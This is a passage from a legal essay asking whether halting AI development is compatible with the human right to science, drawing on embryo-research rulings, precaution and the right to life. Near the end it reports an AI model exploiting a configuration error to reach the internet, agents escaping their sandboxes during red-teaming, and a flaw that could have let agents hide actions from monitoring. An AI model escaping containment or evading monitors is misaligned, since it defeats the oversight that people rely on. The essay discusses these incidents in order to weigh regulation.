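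This case and the Costa Rican one both set the protection of embryos against a use of science, but the courts reached opposite results, partly because they work differently. The Inter-American Court saw no need to consider whether Costa Rica had any margin of appreciation. The claimants had also lost different things. The Costa Rican couples wanted to become parents through an established treatment, while Parrillo wanted to contribute to research that might someday help strangers. The European Court expressly noted that her case did not concern parenthood.

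Italian scientists could also import stem cell lines made abroad by destroying embryos, which critics of the law considered a contradiction. The European Court did not think this made the ban unlawful, whereas Costa Rica's tolerance of artificial insemination had counted against its ban. A country that banned large training runs at home but let its people use foreign models would face a similar charge of inconsistency, and these two cases do not settle whether that charge would succeed.

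### The Committee's only ruling on a research ban

In *S.C. and G.P. v. Italy*, a couple challenged the same Italian law before the Committee, this time relying directly on article 15. Cesare Romano, Boggio's co-author, represented them. S.C. carries a hereditary disease that deforms the bones. In 2009 she and her partner had ten embryos produced by IVF, and the clinic could test six. Only one of those was free of the disease, and it had a low chance of implanting. UN News (2019) reports that S.C. feared a miscarriage and tried to withdraw her consent to the transfer. The clinic told her that the law did not allow this and threatened to sue. She gave in and later miscarried. The clinic also refused to release the other nine embryos for research.

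Italy's Constitutional Court considered the country's ban on embryo research in 2016. It described the issue as a conflict between the right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and the rights of the embryo, and left the legislature to balance them.

The outcome is in the Committee's *Views* of March 2019. The Committee found that forcing the transfer had violated S.C.'s right to health. It declared the claims about research inadmissible and so never decided whether the ban was compatible with article 15. Italy had not asked it to reject them. The Committee took up the point itself and dealt separately with each of the couple's arguments:

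- **Benefit.** The couple argued that the ban slowed the search for a cure that would help them and their relatives. The Committee would have accepted this claim if they had shown "a probable, or at least a reasonable, link" between donating these embryos and better treatment for them personally. They had shown only that embryo research in general was promising, and it was not even clear that anyone would use their embryos to study this disease.
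- **Participation.** They argued that donating embryos was a way of taking part in science. The Committee left open whether the Covenant protected participation at all, and held that they had not shown that a donor participates in the research.
- **Freedom of research.** They argued that the ban had no legitimate purpose. But neither of them had ever intended to do research, so they were not victims of a restriction on it.

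General Comment 25 has since included participation in the right, which removes one doubt about the couple's second argument, though they would still have to show that donating counts as participating. The requirement of a link to a personal benefit probably matters more for AI. A patient who objected to a ban on large training runs would have to connect the forbidden model to a treatment for their own disease. General evidence that AI helps medicine would probably not be enough, just as general evidence about stem cells was not.

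The third argument failed for a reason that would not apply to a scientist whose own project the ban had stopped. That scientist would have been a victim, and the Committee would have had to consider whether Italy could justify the law. An AI researcher in the same position would have a better chance of a ruling than any patient, provided that the country had joined the Optional Protocol. The Committee would probably examine an AI ban closely, because when it considered the right to health in this case, it placed the burden of justification on the state and required limitations to be "strictly necessary" for the general welfare.

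### Geoengineering

An embryo experiment endangers few people, if any, but solar geoengineering might affect everyone. It would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, for example off particles that aircraft release high in the atmosphere. It might reduce the harm from climate change, but it could also alter rainfall in countries that never agreed to it, and temperatures could rise quickly if a large-scale program stopped.

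In *The Human Right to Science and Its Relationship to International Environmental Law* (2020), Anna-Maria Hubert, a specialist in environmental law, examines how the right fits with duties to prevent environmental damage. She also drafted a code of conduct for geoengineering research, which would allow research to go ahead if scientists assessed the possible effects of outdoor experiments in advance and involved the public. The code treats the danger as a reason to supervise experiments according to the risk each one poses.

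States have taken a broadly similar approach. In 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted non-binding guidance against geoengineering that may affect biodiversity until there is an adequate scientific basis for it. The guidance exempts small studies in controlled settings if their effects are assessed first. Without such an exemption, it would rule out the research needed to meet its own condition, as a total ban on drug research can.

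In 2021 Harvard researchers planned to fly a balloon over northern Sweden to test equipment for a later experiment. The Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, and several environmental groups objected. The Swedish Space Corporation called off the flight, even though it would have released no particles. The researchers do not seem to have claimed that this violated their freedom of research. Their opponents could themselves have appealed to the right to science, because it includes a say in the direction of research.

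The comparison with AI holds well for the scale of the harm but less well for how to study it. A scientist can release a kilogram of particles knowing that it will not noticeably affect the climate. AI developers can also start small, but they may learn little from a small model about what a much larger one could do, and supporters of a halt fear the larger one. Those supporters could accept Hubert's approach in principle and still say that some AI experiments are unsafe at any size. They would need evidence for that, and would also have to explain why research on existing models would not be enough.

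### What separated strong claims from weak ones

| Dispute | What people wanted | Who complained | What remained lawful | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Artavia Murillo* | An established treatment | Infertile couples, some in mid-treatment | No IVF, in practice | Ban violated private and family life |
| *Parrillo* | To donate embryos to research | A donor | Research on imported cell lines | Ban upheld |
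| *S.C. and G.P.* | To donate embryos to research, and to refuse a transfer | A couple affected by a hereditary disease | Research on imported cell lines | Research claims inadmissible; forced transfer violated the right to health |
| Germline moratorium | Clinical use of a new technique | Nobody, in court | Laboratory research | No ruling |
| Geoengineering guidance | Large outdoor experiments | Nobody, in court | Small controlled studies | No ruling |

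No one won any of these disputes on the right to science alone. It helped in *Artavia Murillo* because the couples could combine it with their rights over family life, and S.C. won on her right to refuse medical treatment. Someone challenging an AI halt should therefore look for a second right that the halt affects, such as health for a patient or free expression for a researcher barred from publishing.

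Whether the technology already existed mattered a great deal. The Costa Rican couples could name the treatment they had lost, and the Court did not ask them to prove that it would have worked. S.C. and her partner wanted the results of future research, and the Committee rejected their claim as speculative. Withdrawing an AI system that people depend on is like the Costa Rican case, but most of what people mean by halting AI, including a halt to training future models, is like S.C.'s.

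This partly explains who brought the claims, since only an existing technology has users who can show how a ban has affected them. Researchers can show this too, but none brought any of the three cases, so nobody has tested how strong a researcher's claim would be on the merits.

Even a nearly total ban can survive, as Italy's ban on destructive embryo research did when the European Court upheld it. The objection to Costa Rica's ban was that it left some people with no alternative. A cap on the largest training runs would be easier to defend because smaller and existing models would remain available. A halt with no end date might be more vulnerable, depending on the condition for lifting it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group, published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be developed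 safely, and strong public support. These conditions resemble those that Lander and colleagues proposed, and scientists could conceivably meet them. A government that instead demanded proof that no accident could ever happen would repeat Costa Rica's mistake.

The greatest difference is who would be harmed. In the IVF case, the Court found no one whose rights the treatment threatened. Advanced AI, if its critics are right, threatens the lives of people who never chose to take the risk, including people in countries without an AI industry. Only geoengineering poses a comparable risk, and no court has considered a challenge to limits on it. A state halting AI could therefore claim a far more important purpose than Costa Rica or Italy could.

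A danger that crosses borders is harder for one country to prevent. Costa Rica could at least stop embryos from being lost in its own clinics. If one country stopped training large models while others continued, its people might remain almost as exposed as before, and a court that followed *Artavia Murillo* would ask how much the ban had protected them. An international halt would be easier to justify on that ground than a national one, although it would also restrict the research of many more people.

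## Protection from the harms of science

Costa Rica and Italy restricted science to protect embryos. A state that halted AI would say that it was protecting people, who have human rights. Human rights law protects them partly through the right to science itself and partly through other rights, above all the right to life. This protection matters to premise 5 of the objection, because a state can justify a restriction more easily if it already has a duty under human rights law to prevent the harm.

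### Protection as part of the right to science

In 1947 Humphrey left out the duty to protect citizens from some uses of discoveries, and it never got into article 15. The Venice Statement revived the idea in 2009, treating protection from the abuse and adverse effects of science as one part of the right, alongside good conditions for research and access to the results. On this view, people harmed by a technology may have a complaint under the same right as people who cannot get it.

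The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights is less direct about protection. It does not include protection among the five elements of the right that it lists in General Comment 25, and it spreads the relevant duties over several paragraphs. In paragraph 74 it writes that states "have to" adopt policies that both expand the benefits of new technologies and reduce their risks, and it gives neither aim priority. A government would neglect this duty if it encouraged ever larger AI models and made no safety rules. It would also neglect it by permanently stopping all work on AI, unless its people could still benefit from existing systems.

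Paragraph 81, in which the Committee asks for agreements against the gravest technological risks, gives more support to a halt. One of the risks it names is "the *development* of dangerous technologies", such as autonomous weapons, so the Committee does not assume that states should act only after someone uses a technology. The list is open-ended, but a supporter of a halt would have to show that advanced AI belongs on it, since a general-purpose model, unlike a weapon, does not exist to do harm. An agreement that reduced the danger without halting development would also satisfy the paragraph.

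In September 2021 Michelle Bachelet, then the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called for a moratorium on the sale and use of AI systems that pose a serious risk to human rights, until adequate safeguards are in place. She also called for a ban on AI applications that cannot be used in compliance with human rights law. Her main concerns were surveillance, profiling and automated decisions about people's lives, and she did not propose restricting the development of more capable systems. Her call did not bind any state, but it is a useful precedent for supporters of a halt because the UN's most senior human rights official asked for a pause on some AI systems to protect rights.

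### The precautionary principle

In paragraph 56 the Committee adopts the precautionary principle. When an action or policy may lead to unacceptable harm, states should act to avoid or reduce that harm, even if scientists are not yet certain about it. The Committee took its definition of unacceptable harm from a 2005 report by UNESCO's advisory commission on the ethics of science. Harm to people or the environment is unacceptable if it meets any one of four descriptions:

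- It threatens human life or health.
- It is serious and effectively irreversible.
- It is inequitable to present or future generations.
- Someone imposes it without adequate consideration of the human rights of those affected.

Human extinction would clearly meet the first two descriptions. A system that gave a small group lasting power over everyone else might meet the third. The fourth instead concerns how people come to suffer the harm, so a fairly modest harm could meet it if nobody had considered the victims' rights.

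Taken alone, paragraph 56 would cover almost any new technology, because it sets no minimum probability of harm and nearly every technology may endanger somebody's health. The Committee narrows the principle in paragraph 57, acknowledging that precaution is controversial when states apply it to research itself rather than to the uses of science. Precaution "should not hinder and prevent scientific progress", but should still be able to address risks to health and the environment. In paragraph 71, the Committee asks states to apply the principle carefully to research with health risks, including risks that arise later from applications of the research.

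This gives precaution a smaller role than supporters of a halt might hope. The principle lets a state act without waiting for proof that the harm will occur, but the state must still meet the conditions of article 4, including proportionality. If the measure restricts the content of research, the state also bears the strict burden of justification in paragraph 22. The Committee does not explain how a state can meet that burden with uncertain evidence. Perhaps the best reading is that the state must show with some care that the danger is credible and grave, but not that it is likely.

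### How the Committee changed its draft

Uprimny and Mancisidor's draft of January 2020 warned both that states could apply precaution too broadly and block beneficial progress, and that they could apply it too narrowly and ignore serious harms. The final text keeps the first warning but replaces the second with the milder sentence about addressing risks. The draft's discussion of precaution also did not distinguish research from its applications. The draft said that states should ensure the "innocuous character" of new applications they certify and take due account of the precautionary principle. The final text's paragraph on certification contains neither instruction.

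The draft expressed concern about blocking "scientific progress which is beneficial for humanity", a phrase that could cover only the beneficial kind. The final text also adds a comma after "progress", so it describes scientific progress in general as beneficial. The comma is too small a change to base a legal argument on, but it is consistent with the other changes.

Some changes to the draft favour restraint. The Committee deleted "morally" from the phrase "morally unacceptable harm", which spared governments an argument about whose morality counts. It also recommended human rights impact assessments to identify risks early, and added the paragraph on health risks. The final text says that new technologies themselves need global regulation, whereas the draft asked for regulation only of "some of the more serious risks" they pose.

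The Committee therefore mainly protected research from precaution, rather than weakening precaution in general. A state could cite the final text with some confidence to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, and with less confidence to stop the company from training one, although it could argue that training is not purely research.

### Duties to anticipate

Besson (2023), in *Anticipation under the human right to science*, gives a more systematic account of what states owe before any harm has happened. She argues that the right to science protects people's interest both in the good effects of science and in protection from its bad ones. States therefore have duties to anticipate both, by identifying and promoting what is likely to benefit people and guarding against what may hurt them.

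According to Besson, states have a duty of precaution while serious and irreversible harm is possible but uncertain, and a duty of prevention once science has established that the harm will occur. Both duties apply to AI. Criminals are known to use AI to imitate people's voices and defraud their relatives, so states have a duty to prevent this. It is uncertain whether people could lose control of a much more capable system, so that danger calls for precaution.

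Both duties require due diligence, meaning the care that a reasonable, well-organised state would take, rather than a guarantee that nothing goes wrong. On Besson's account, a state fails this standard only if it knew or should have known about the risk and could have acted on it. A country with a leading AI company can do much more than one with no AI industry, which can do little except press other governments to act. She adds that human rights law has usually confined these duties to "real" and "immediate" risks. This threshold is a problem for arguments about future AI.

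Besson also thinks that most writers misidentify the harm that the right to science covers. When a technology threatens people's lives or health, the duty to protect them comes from their rights to life and health, which limit the right to science from outside. The right to science itself mainly covers harm to science as something everyone can share in, as would happen if AI filled journals with unreliable papers. Extinction would end science too, but it seems odd to count that as the main objection to extinction. If Besson is right, supporters of a halt who fear mass death should rely mainly on the right to life.

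She objects that the Committee borrowed General Comment 25's definition of precaution from outside human rights law. She also argues that the definition of the fourth kind of unacceptable harm is circular, because it depends on whether someone adequately considered people's rights, when the purpose of the exercise is to work out what those rights require. She rejects adding up harms and benefits because human rights are supposed to protect individuals from losing out whenever the majority would gain.

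Besson's final criticism is particularly relevant to AI. If precaution depends on scientific certainty, then uncertainty becomes a reason for more research on the dangerous technology, and that research makes the technology's deployment harder to avoid. An AI company could argue, for example, that it must build a more powerful model to find out whether such models are safe. The argument may sometimes be right, since some questions about large models may be impossible to answer without building them, but a government that accepted it every time would never halt AI development.

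It is less clear what should replace cost-benefit comparison. Besson wants decisions to rely more on legal reasoning and public participation. But article 4 requires a restriction to be proportionate, and nobody can judge proportionality without some idea of what people would gain and lose.

*The Human Right to Science*, a report on a 2022 expert workshop, puts more weight on benefits. It comes from GESDA, a Geneva foundation that tries to anticipate scientific advances. The report says precaution may be a reason to promote uncertain benefits as well as to avoid uncertain harms, and suggests that anticipation could be a "door-opener" to cautiously lifting bans on heritable genome editing. Anyone who argues for halting AI on the basis of a duty to anticipate should therefore expect opponents to cite the same duty in favor of continuing.

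### Who decides whether a risk is acceptable

For controversial cases, the Committee says that the risks and potential of the research should be made public so that society can decide, through "informed, transparent and participatory public deliberation", whether the risks are acceptable (para. 57). It also says that some decisions about the direction of research or the adoption of a technology should be open to public scrutiny and citizen participation (para. 55), and that everyone should have access, without discrimination, to information about the risks and benefits of science (para. 17).

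Besson gives two examples of public participation in decisions about science. Citizens' juries in the United Kingdom and Australia have discussed genome editing, and Swiss voters regularly decide on research bans and moratoria. Public participation does not reliably favour or oppose restrictions. Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified crops in 2005, but in 2022 they rejected a ban on animal and human experiments by a large majority.

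A halt that a few people arranged in private would fit badly with these paragraphs. The heads of the leading AI companies, or a few governments at a summit, might agree to stop without giving the patients, workers and scientists affected any say. But the same complaint applies to a race, because people who decide to build a very dangerous system also decide how much risk everyone else must bear, and they rarely ask permission. An opponent of a halt can hardly object that it lacks public consent while accepting a race that also lacks it.

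The opponent could reply that, by default, scientists do not need public approval to begin research. This is true of most research, and GESDA warns that requiring such approval can violate scientific freedom. It also denies that the right to participate includes a right to determine research objectives. These warnings make sense for astronomy or history, but they are less persuasive when an experiment could endanger people outside the laboratory. A workable compromise is to let scientists choose their questions but give the public a say in how much danger their research may impose on others. GESDA's position is close to this. It wants experts to inform decisions about managing risk, but regards the decisions themselves as a matter for society, the courts and other institutions.

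Deliberation also depends on information that AI companies largely control. People cannot judge the risk from a model if its developer keeps the results of safety tests secret. The Committee wants scientists who advise governments to disclose conflicts of interest, which would include shares in an AI company. A government could begin to satisfy paragraph 57 without halting AI, by requiring developers to publish what they know about the dangers.

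A public vote would not settle every legal question. A majority might support a halt because they dislike the industry, but the state would still have to meet the conditions of article 4. It is also unclear which public should decide, because a model trained in California could affect people in Kenya who have no vote there. Besson argues that states share a duty to build international institutions for such risks, and calls their absence an urgent gap.

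Deliberation is slow and developers can train a new model within months, so they may take a risk before people have decided whether it is acceptable. This is a fairly good argument for a short halt, but it works only if the deliberation happens and the government is prepared to lift the halt if people decide to accept the risk.

### The argument from the right to life

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have a legal obligation to act against the risk of human extinction from AI. They fear that people might build a system more capable than themselves, fail to give it aims compatible with human welfare, and then be unable to control it. Their argument has five steps:

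- AI may threaten humanity with extinction, and experts disagree about how likely this is.
- The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law and covers threats of this kind.
- The principle requires states to act and does not merely permit them to.
- Under the right to life, states must protect people from grave threats even when the evidence is uncertain, and whether the danger comes from officials or from companies.
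- States must therefore regulate the development of AI.

This would reach further than the Covenant does. The right to life appears in article 6 of the UN's International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the United States joined in 1992. The main American developers therefore work in a country that has a treaty duty to protect life but none to provide the benefits of science. China has signed the treaty but not ratified it. Druzin and colleagues also regard the right to life as part of customary law, which binds states whatever treaties they have joined.

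Druzin and colleagues slightly overstate the evidence for the first step, but it is adequate, because the argument needs only serious disagreement among experts, and there is plenty of that. They cite a 2022 survey in which more than a third of researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. They add that these respondents put the odds of an existential catastrophe at 10 per cent or higher. But the survey asked researchers in language processing whether such a catastrophe was plausible, not how likely it was.

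### Whether precaution is a general rule of law

The second step is more doubtful. The best-known statement of the precautionary principle is in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which concerns the environment. Under the declaration, states may not use a lack of full scientific certainty to justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. In 2011 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea observed a trend towards making the precautionary approach part of customary law, and in 2024 it held that states must apply the approach to marine pollution from greenhouse gases. Treaties on chemicals, biotechnology and food safety also contain versions of the principle.

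Druzin and colleagues conclude that the precautionary principle now extends to dangerous technologies in general, but several of the authorities they cite disagree. In 1998 the appeals body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) found that the principle still lacked an authoritative formulation, at least outside environmental law. A WTO panel wrote in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as a general principle. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst argued in 2007 that in general international law it applied only to the environment. The law may have changed since then, but the newer rulings in favour of precaution are about the sea and the climate, and no court has applied the principle to AI.

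Lawyers also disagree about what the precautionary principle requires. Antônio Augusto Cançado Trindade, a judge of the International Court of Justice, thought it could oblige states to act. James Crawford, who later joined the same court, described it as justifying regulation while a risk is still uncertain. On Crawford's reading, the principle allows a state to regulate AI as a precaution but does not require it to.

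The weaker reading may be enough to answer the objection to halting AI. If the objection is that a halt is unlawful, a state needs only to justify the halt, not to show that it had a duty to impose one. In a trade dispute over asbestos, the WTO's appeals body held that a state setting health policy may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. If the same approach applied under article 4, a government could impose a halt even if most AI researchers thought the danger remote. But the core obligation concerning "generally accepted" scientific evidence would count against relying on a minority. A government would have a stronger case if it relied on evidence that most researchers accept, such as the fact that nobody can yet reliably predict what a much larger model will do.

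### How foreseeable the threat must be

The argument does not depend on precaution being a general rule, because the right to life has its own case law. The difficulty is how much evidence of danger that case law requires.

In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), a case about a threat to particular people, the European Court of Human Rights asked whether the police knew or should have known of "a real and immediate risk" to life. The risk of extinction from a system that does not exist yet would hardly pass this test. Druzin and colleagues reply that the test applies to attacks on individuals, and that courts require less when an activity endangers the public at large. They rely most on the UN Human Rights Committee (not the body that wrote General Comment 25), whose General Comment No. 36 of 2019 requires states to respond to "reasonably foreseeable threats", even if nobody has died.

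The Human Rights Committee's decisions are less helpful to Druzin and colleagues. They cite *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), in which Indigenous people from low-lying islands complained that rising seas might make their homes uninhabitable within 10 to 15 years. The Committee considered a threat that far in the future, but it did not find that Australia had violated the islanders' right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect them. It did find violations of other rights. A government could likewise argue that it still has time to protect people from AI, although this argument gets weaker as systems become more capable and the government continues to do nothing.

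The European cases on dangerous activities also mostly concern known hazards. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people, two years after experts had warned of such an explosion. *Tătar v. Romania* (2009) is closer to AI. The Court cited the precautionary principle when it found that Romania had neither seriously assessed the risks of a gold mine that used cyanide nor told the public about them. But the case concerned the right to respect for private and family life, and it supports a duty to investigate the dangers of advanced AI and publish the results much better than it supports a duty to stop.

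Governments have made it harder for themselves to claim that they could not foresee the danger. In September 2023 Britain's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, told the UN General Assembly that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A court might still decide that foreseeing a possibility does not make the threat "reasonably foreseeable". Opponents of California's SB 1047 made roughly that point when they called the dangers behind the bill speculative fiction.

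Even on a cautious reading, the cases seem to require states at least to assess the risk and keep their assessment up to date. A duty to take costly action against extinction is a reasonable extension of these cases, but no court has yet recognized one.

### From a duty to regulate to a duty to halt

Even if Druzin and colleagues' whole argument succeeds, it shows only that states must regulate AI. They deliberately leave open what form the regulation should take. In the European cases, states had to regulate the licensing, operation, security and supervision of a dangerous activity, but had some freedom to choose the means. Turkey, for example, was not expected to close every rubbish tip. A state could presumably meet a similar duty for AI with licences for large training runs, independent tests and powers to intervene in an emergency.

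Two of their arguments come closer to supporting a halt. They think it logical to make AI developers prove that their products are safe, because the developers know most about them. They also propose that nobody should put an AI product on the market until its potential adverse effects "are fully understood". They concede that reversing the burden of proof in this way lacks sufficient international support, and the International Court of Justice declined to do so in a 2010 case about pulp mills. Requiring full understanding is also too strict. Nobody fully understands the effects of a complex technology in advance, so the requirement would be about as hard to meet as Costa Rica's demand for IVF without any loss of embryos. It also applies to the sale of products, but a system that escaped human control during testing would be dangerous even if it was never sold.

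Their other argument is more promising. States may not arbitrarily take life, so any AI system that a state builds must be compatible with the right to life. If no one can design it that way, they write, states must reconsider whether the programme itself is compatible with that right. This implies a duty to stop a line of development if the threat to life is serious enough, no milder measure can control it, and stopping would reduce it. Article 4 already sets similar conditions for states that want to restrict research, so the disagreement is mostly about facts, such as whether licensing and testing are enough to control the threat.

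The last condition matters most for a country acting alone, because the right to life would not require a national halt that protected nobody. The right might instead require the country to negotiate. Druzin and colleagues interpret precaution partly as a duty to cooperate, and note that the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea ordered Ireland and the United Kingdom to exchange information about the risks of a British nuclear plant.

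The right to life also gives foreigners a stronger claim than the right to science does. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has advised that a state can be responsible for significant damage abroad caused by activity on its territory. If that reasoning applies to AI, the British government might owe people in Kenya protection from a dangerous system built in London, although it does not owe them continued research that might help them. This difference makes sense because people generally have a stronger duty not to endanger strangers than to invent things for them.

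### The dangers of delay

Critics of precaution argue that it can justify opposite conclusions. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein wrote that it could be "paralyzing", because regulation and inaction both carry risks. Druzin and colleagues report that John McGinnis applies a similar argument to AI, weighing certain and substantial benefits against a danger that experts disagree about. He would postpone regulation until regulators know more.

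The wording of General Comment 25 gives this objection some support. Paragraph 56 applies to any "action or policy" that may cause unacceptable harm, and a halt is a policy. A halt that delayed a treatment for a fatal disease would arguably threaten life, and the deaths would be irreversible. The right to life can also support the objection. The Human Rights Committee includes AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria among the threats that states must address, and UNESCO has encouraged states to use AI to improve health and protect life. GESDA says that precautionary measures should not disproportionately damage scientific freedom or opportunities for future generations. A halt might even increase the danger from AI if it stopped careful developers while careless ones continued elsewhere.

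Druzin and colleagues reply first that the Rio Declaration requires "cost-effective" measures, which means choosing the cheapest way to achieve an aim, not showing that the aim is worth the cost. This reply is weak, because article 4 requires a state to compare the burdens of a restriction with its benefits. Their better reply is that Sunstein, the best-known critic of precaution, himself accepts an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for cases where the worst outcome would be catastrophic and nobody can assign it a probability. He favours a large margin of safety in such cases, and AI may be one of them.

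A halt may provide a margin of safety, but people may die while it lasts. There are still some reasons to treat this danger differently from the danger of AI itself. A state can fight malaria in many ways without advanced AI, but a halt may be the only way to remove a danger that comes from the AI system. A government can also end a halt if evidence shows it was a mistake, while nobody could reverse an extinction. This second reason is weaker than it looks, because ending a halt does not help the people who died during it. It still supports a halt that a government reviews at fixed intervals over one with no end date.

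The argument from delay is most convincing against a long halt that covers medical research, and least convincing against a short one that leaves existing models and specialised tools in use. Precaution alone cannot decide either case, because it gives a government a reason not to ignore an uncertain danger but no way to judge which of two uncertain dangers is worse.

### Future generations

Both sides also appeal to future generations. The Committee lists harm that is inequitable to them among its four kinds of unacceptable harm, but does not say whether they have rights. Besson thinks international human rights law contains no such rights. Living people may have responsibilities towards their successors, but nobody yet holds a corresponding right.

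The *Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations*, drafted by Liebenberg, Khalfan and colleagues (2023), take the opposite view, that human rights law "does not limit itself to present generations". PILA, an Irish public interest law group, reports in its notice *Signatories adopt the Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations* (2023) that 58 experts adopted the 36 principles in February 2023 to clarify the present state of international law. The original signatories included current and former UN Special Rapporteurs. The principles do not bind states, however, and Besson's doubts show that specialists disagree about whether they describe the law or try to improve it.

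The principles treat scientific research that poses a foreseeable and substantial risk to the rights of future generations as a possible violation of a state's duties, and give geoengineering as an example. Advanced AI would be a natural addition. *The Maastricht Principles*, an article on the human rights website OpenGlobalRights, lists the unpredictable consequences of rapid AI development among the threats to humanity's future. But a state would again have to show that the risk was foreseeable and substantial, so the same difficulties arise as under the right to life.

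Future people's rights are also an awkward basis for objecting to extinction. If humanity died out, there would be no future generations, so it is hard to say whose rights the extinction would have violated apart from those of the people it killed, who are already covered by the ordinary right to life. Future generations' rights are a better basis for objecting to disasters that people survive, such as a permanent loss of political freedom to whoever controls the most powerful AI systems.

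Opponents of a halt can also appeal to future generations. GESDA argues that research on genetically modified trees must continue because the trees may become important as the climate changes, even if nobody needs them today, and opponents could say the same of AI. Future people would probably want to inherit both the benefits of science and a world in which they could still make their own decisions. If a halt of a few years made AI safer, people in the distant future would lose very little, since they would still receive the benefits. Most of the loss would fall on people alive now, especially those who are ill.

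## The test applied to four ways of halting AI

A person who is ill now might lose nothing from a company's short pause but a great deal from a ban that lasted decades. The result of the article 4 test likewise depends on whether a state has acted at all, how long the halt lasts, what would end it, whether medical AI can continue, whether the state also restricts research, and whether a milder measure would work.

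### OpenAI's pause in 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of them exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. According to its statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

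The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that evaluate AI safety, found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents prevent hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

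Article 4 does not apply to OpenAI's pause because no state ordered it. If a government had ordered it on the same terms, under a general law that allowed it, the order would probably have passed the test easily. The pause responded to a specific incident and lasted 11 days, and the company could meet the condition for resuming, which was to find and repair the flaws. However, OpenAI itself decided when it had met that condition. This does not infringe anyone's right to science, but it gives the public little assurance.

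The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, finds a pause relatively attractive when a leading developer spends its lead on extra precautions. Such a pause needs no enforcement agency and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. Because it ends then, it cannot achieve what most supporters of a halt want. Bostrom thinks the current leader is only a few months ahead.

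### A national cap on training

Suppose the British Parliament banned training runs above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the threshold at which EU law presumes systemic risk, until a regulator was satisfied that developers could meet published safety conditions. Because the ban would be a statute, it would meet the requirement that limits on the right be set by law, and preventing a catastrophe would serve the general welfare. Existing products, smaller models and specialised medical tools would remain lawful, so the ban would probably respect the core obligations. Because it would also restrict some research, the government would need strong evidence of danger.

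It is harder to tell how much good the ban would do. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that campaigns for a global halt, so they have no reason to understate what a halt could achieve. Britain would probably gain even less time by stopping alone, since Google could train DeepMind's next model in another country.

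The losses would also be small, because British patients could still use models trained abroad. Proportionality would then depend on whether a slight benefit justified a slight burden, borne mostly by British researchers. The government would have a better case if its cap took effect only when other countries adopted one too, or if it could show that a British cap would make an international agreement more likely.

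An exemption for defence would weaken the case for a halt. Bostrom warns that a pause with a national security exemption could push AI work into the military, where there is less democratic oversight and more interest in destructive uses. A government that exempted its own most dangerous projects would also struggle to argue that it had banned everyone else's to prevent a catastrophe.

### Whether licensing or audits would be enough

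A cap that lifts for any developer that meets the safety conditions is close to a licensing scheme. Under such a scheme, a developer could train a larger model after showing a regulator its plan for containing the model, and independent auditors would test the model at each stage.

Licensing has strong advantages over a ban. METR and Redwood found real weaknesses without stopping anybody's research, and OpenAI's own tests led to repairs within days. A regulator can refuse a reckless laboratory and approve a careful one, whereas a ban stops both. Licensing also lets safety researchers study large models. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after developers build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most tasks, because researchers can then test the real system and use its help. A halt well short of that point forgoes those gains while it lasts.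 If licensing is reasonably capable of preventing the catastrophe, article 4 requires the state to choose it over a ban.

Scher and colleagues reply that nobody, including regulators, knows how to give an advanced system aims compatible with human values. A licence applicant therefore could not show that its system has such aims, which matters most, and an inspector could not check. Nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it either, so auditors may discover a dangerous ability only once the model exists. OpenAI's September incident gives this reply some support, because the company had built the environment from which its model reached the internet.

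The reply seems right about systems that might defeat their controls, but much less convincing about a model only somewhat larger than those already in use. A government would have to say which failures an audit would miss, and why those failures might be catastrophic at its chosen threshold. The most defensible law might be a licensing law under which the regulator grants no licences above the threshold until it has tests it trusts. In practice this would be a ban for the time being, but a developer with good evidence could apply for a licence and challenge a refusal in court. The regulator should say in advance what evidence would be enough. Otherwise it would be setting a condition that nobody could meet, as Costa Rica did with IVF.

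A still milder option is to prepare for a halt without imposing one. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, use the term "Off Switch" for the technical, legal and institutional means of stopping AI development on demand. They think the ability to stop should be uncontroversial even among people who see no need to stop yet. A government could build the Off Switch now and wait for clearer signs of danger before using it.

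Scher and colleagues argue against waiting. They say that no one can reliably tell when dangerous abilities will appear, and that AI chips will meanwhile spread to more places. They add that once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments must control how people use it as well as what others train, which is more invasive. This is a good argument under article 4, because the milder measure today may lead to a harsher one later. But it succeeds only if the danger is fairly close, and experts disagree about whether it is.

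### A treaty that also restricts research

The idea of a treaty is older than the MIRI draft. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a moratorium on dangerous AI development that borrowed principles from the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties. Scher and colleagues have since written out most of what such an agreement would need, with these main terms:

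- States would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors.
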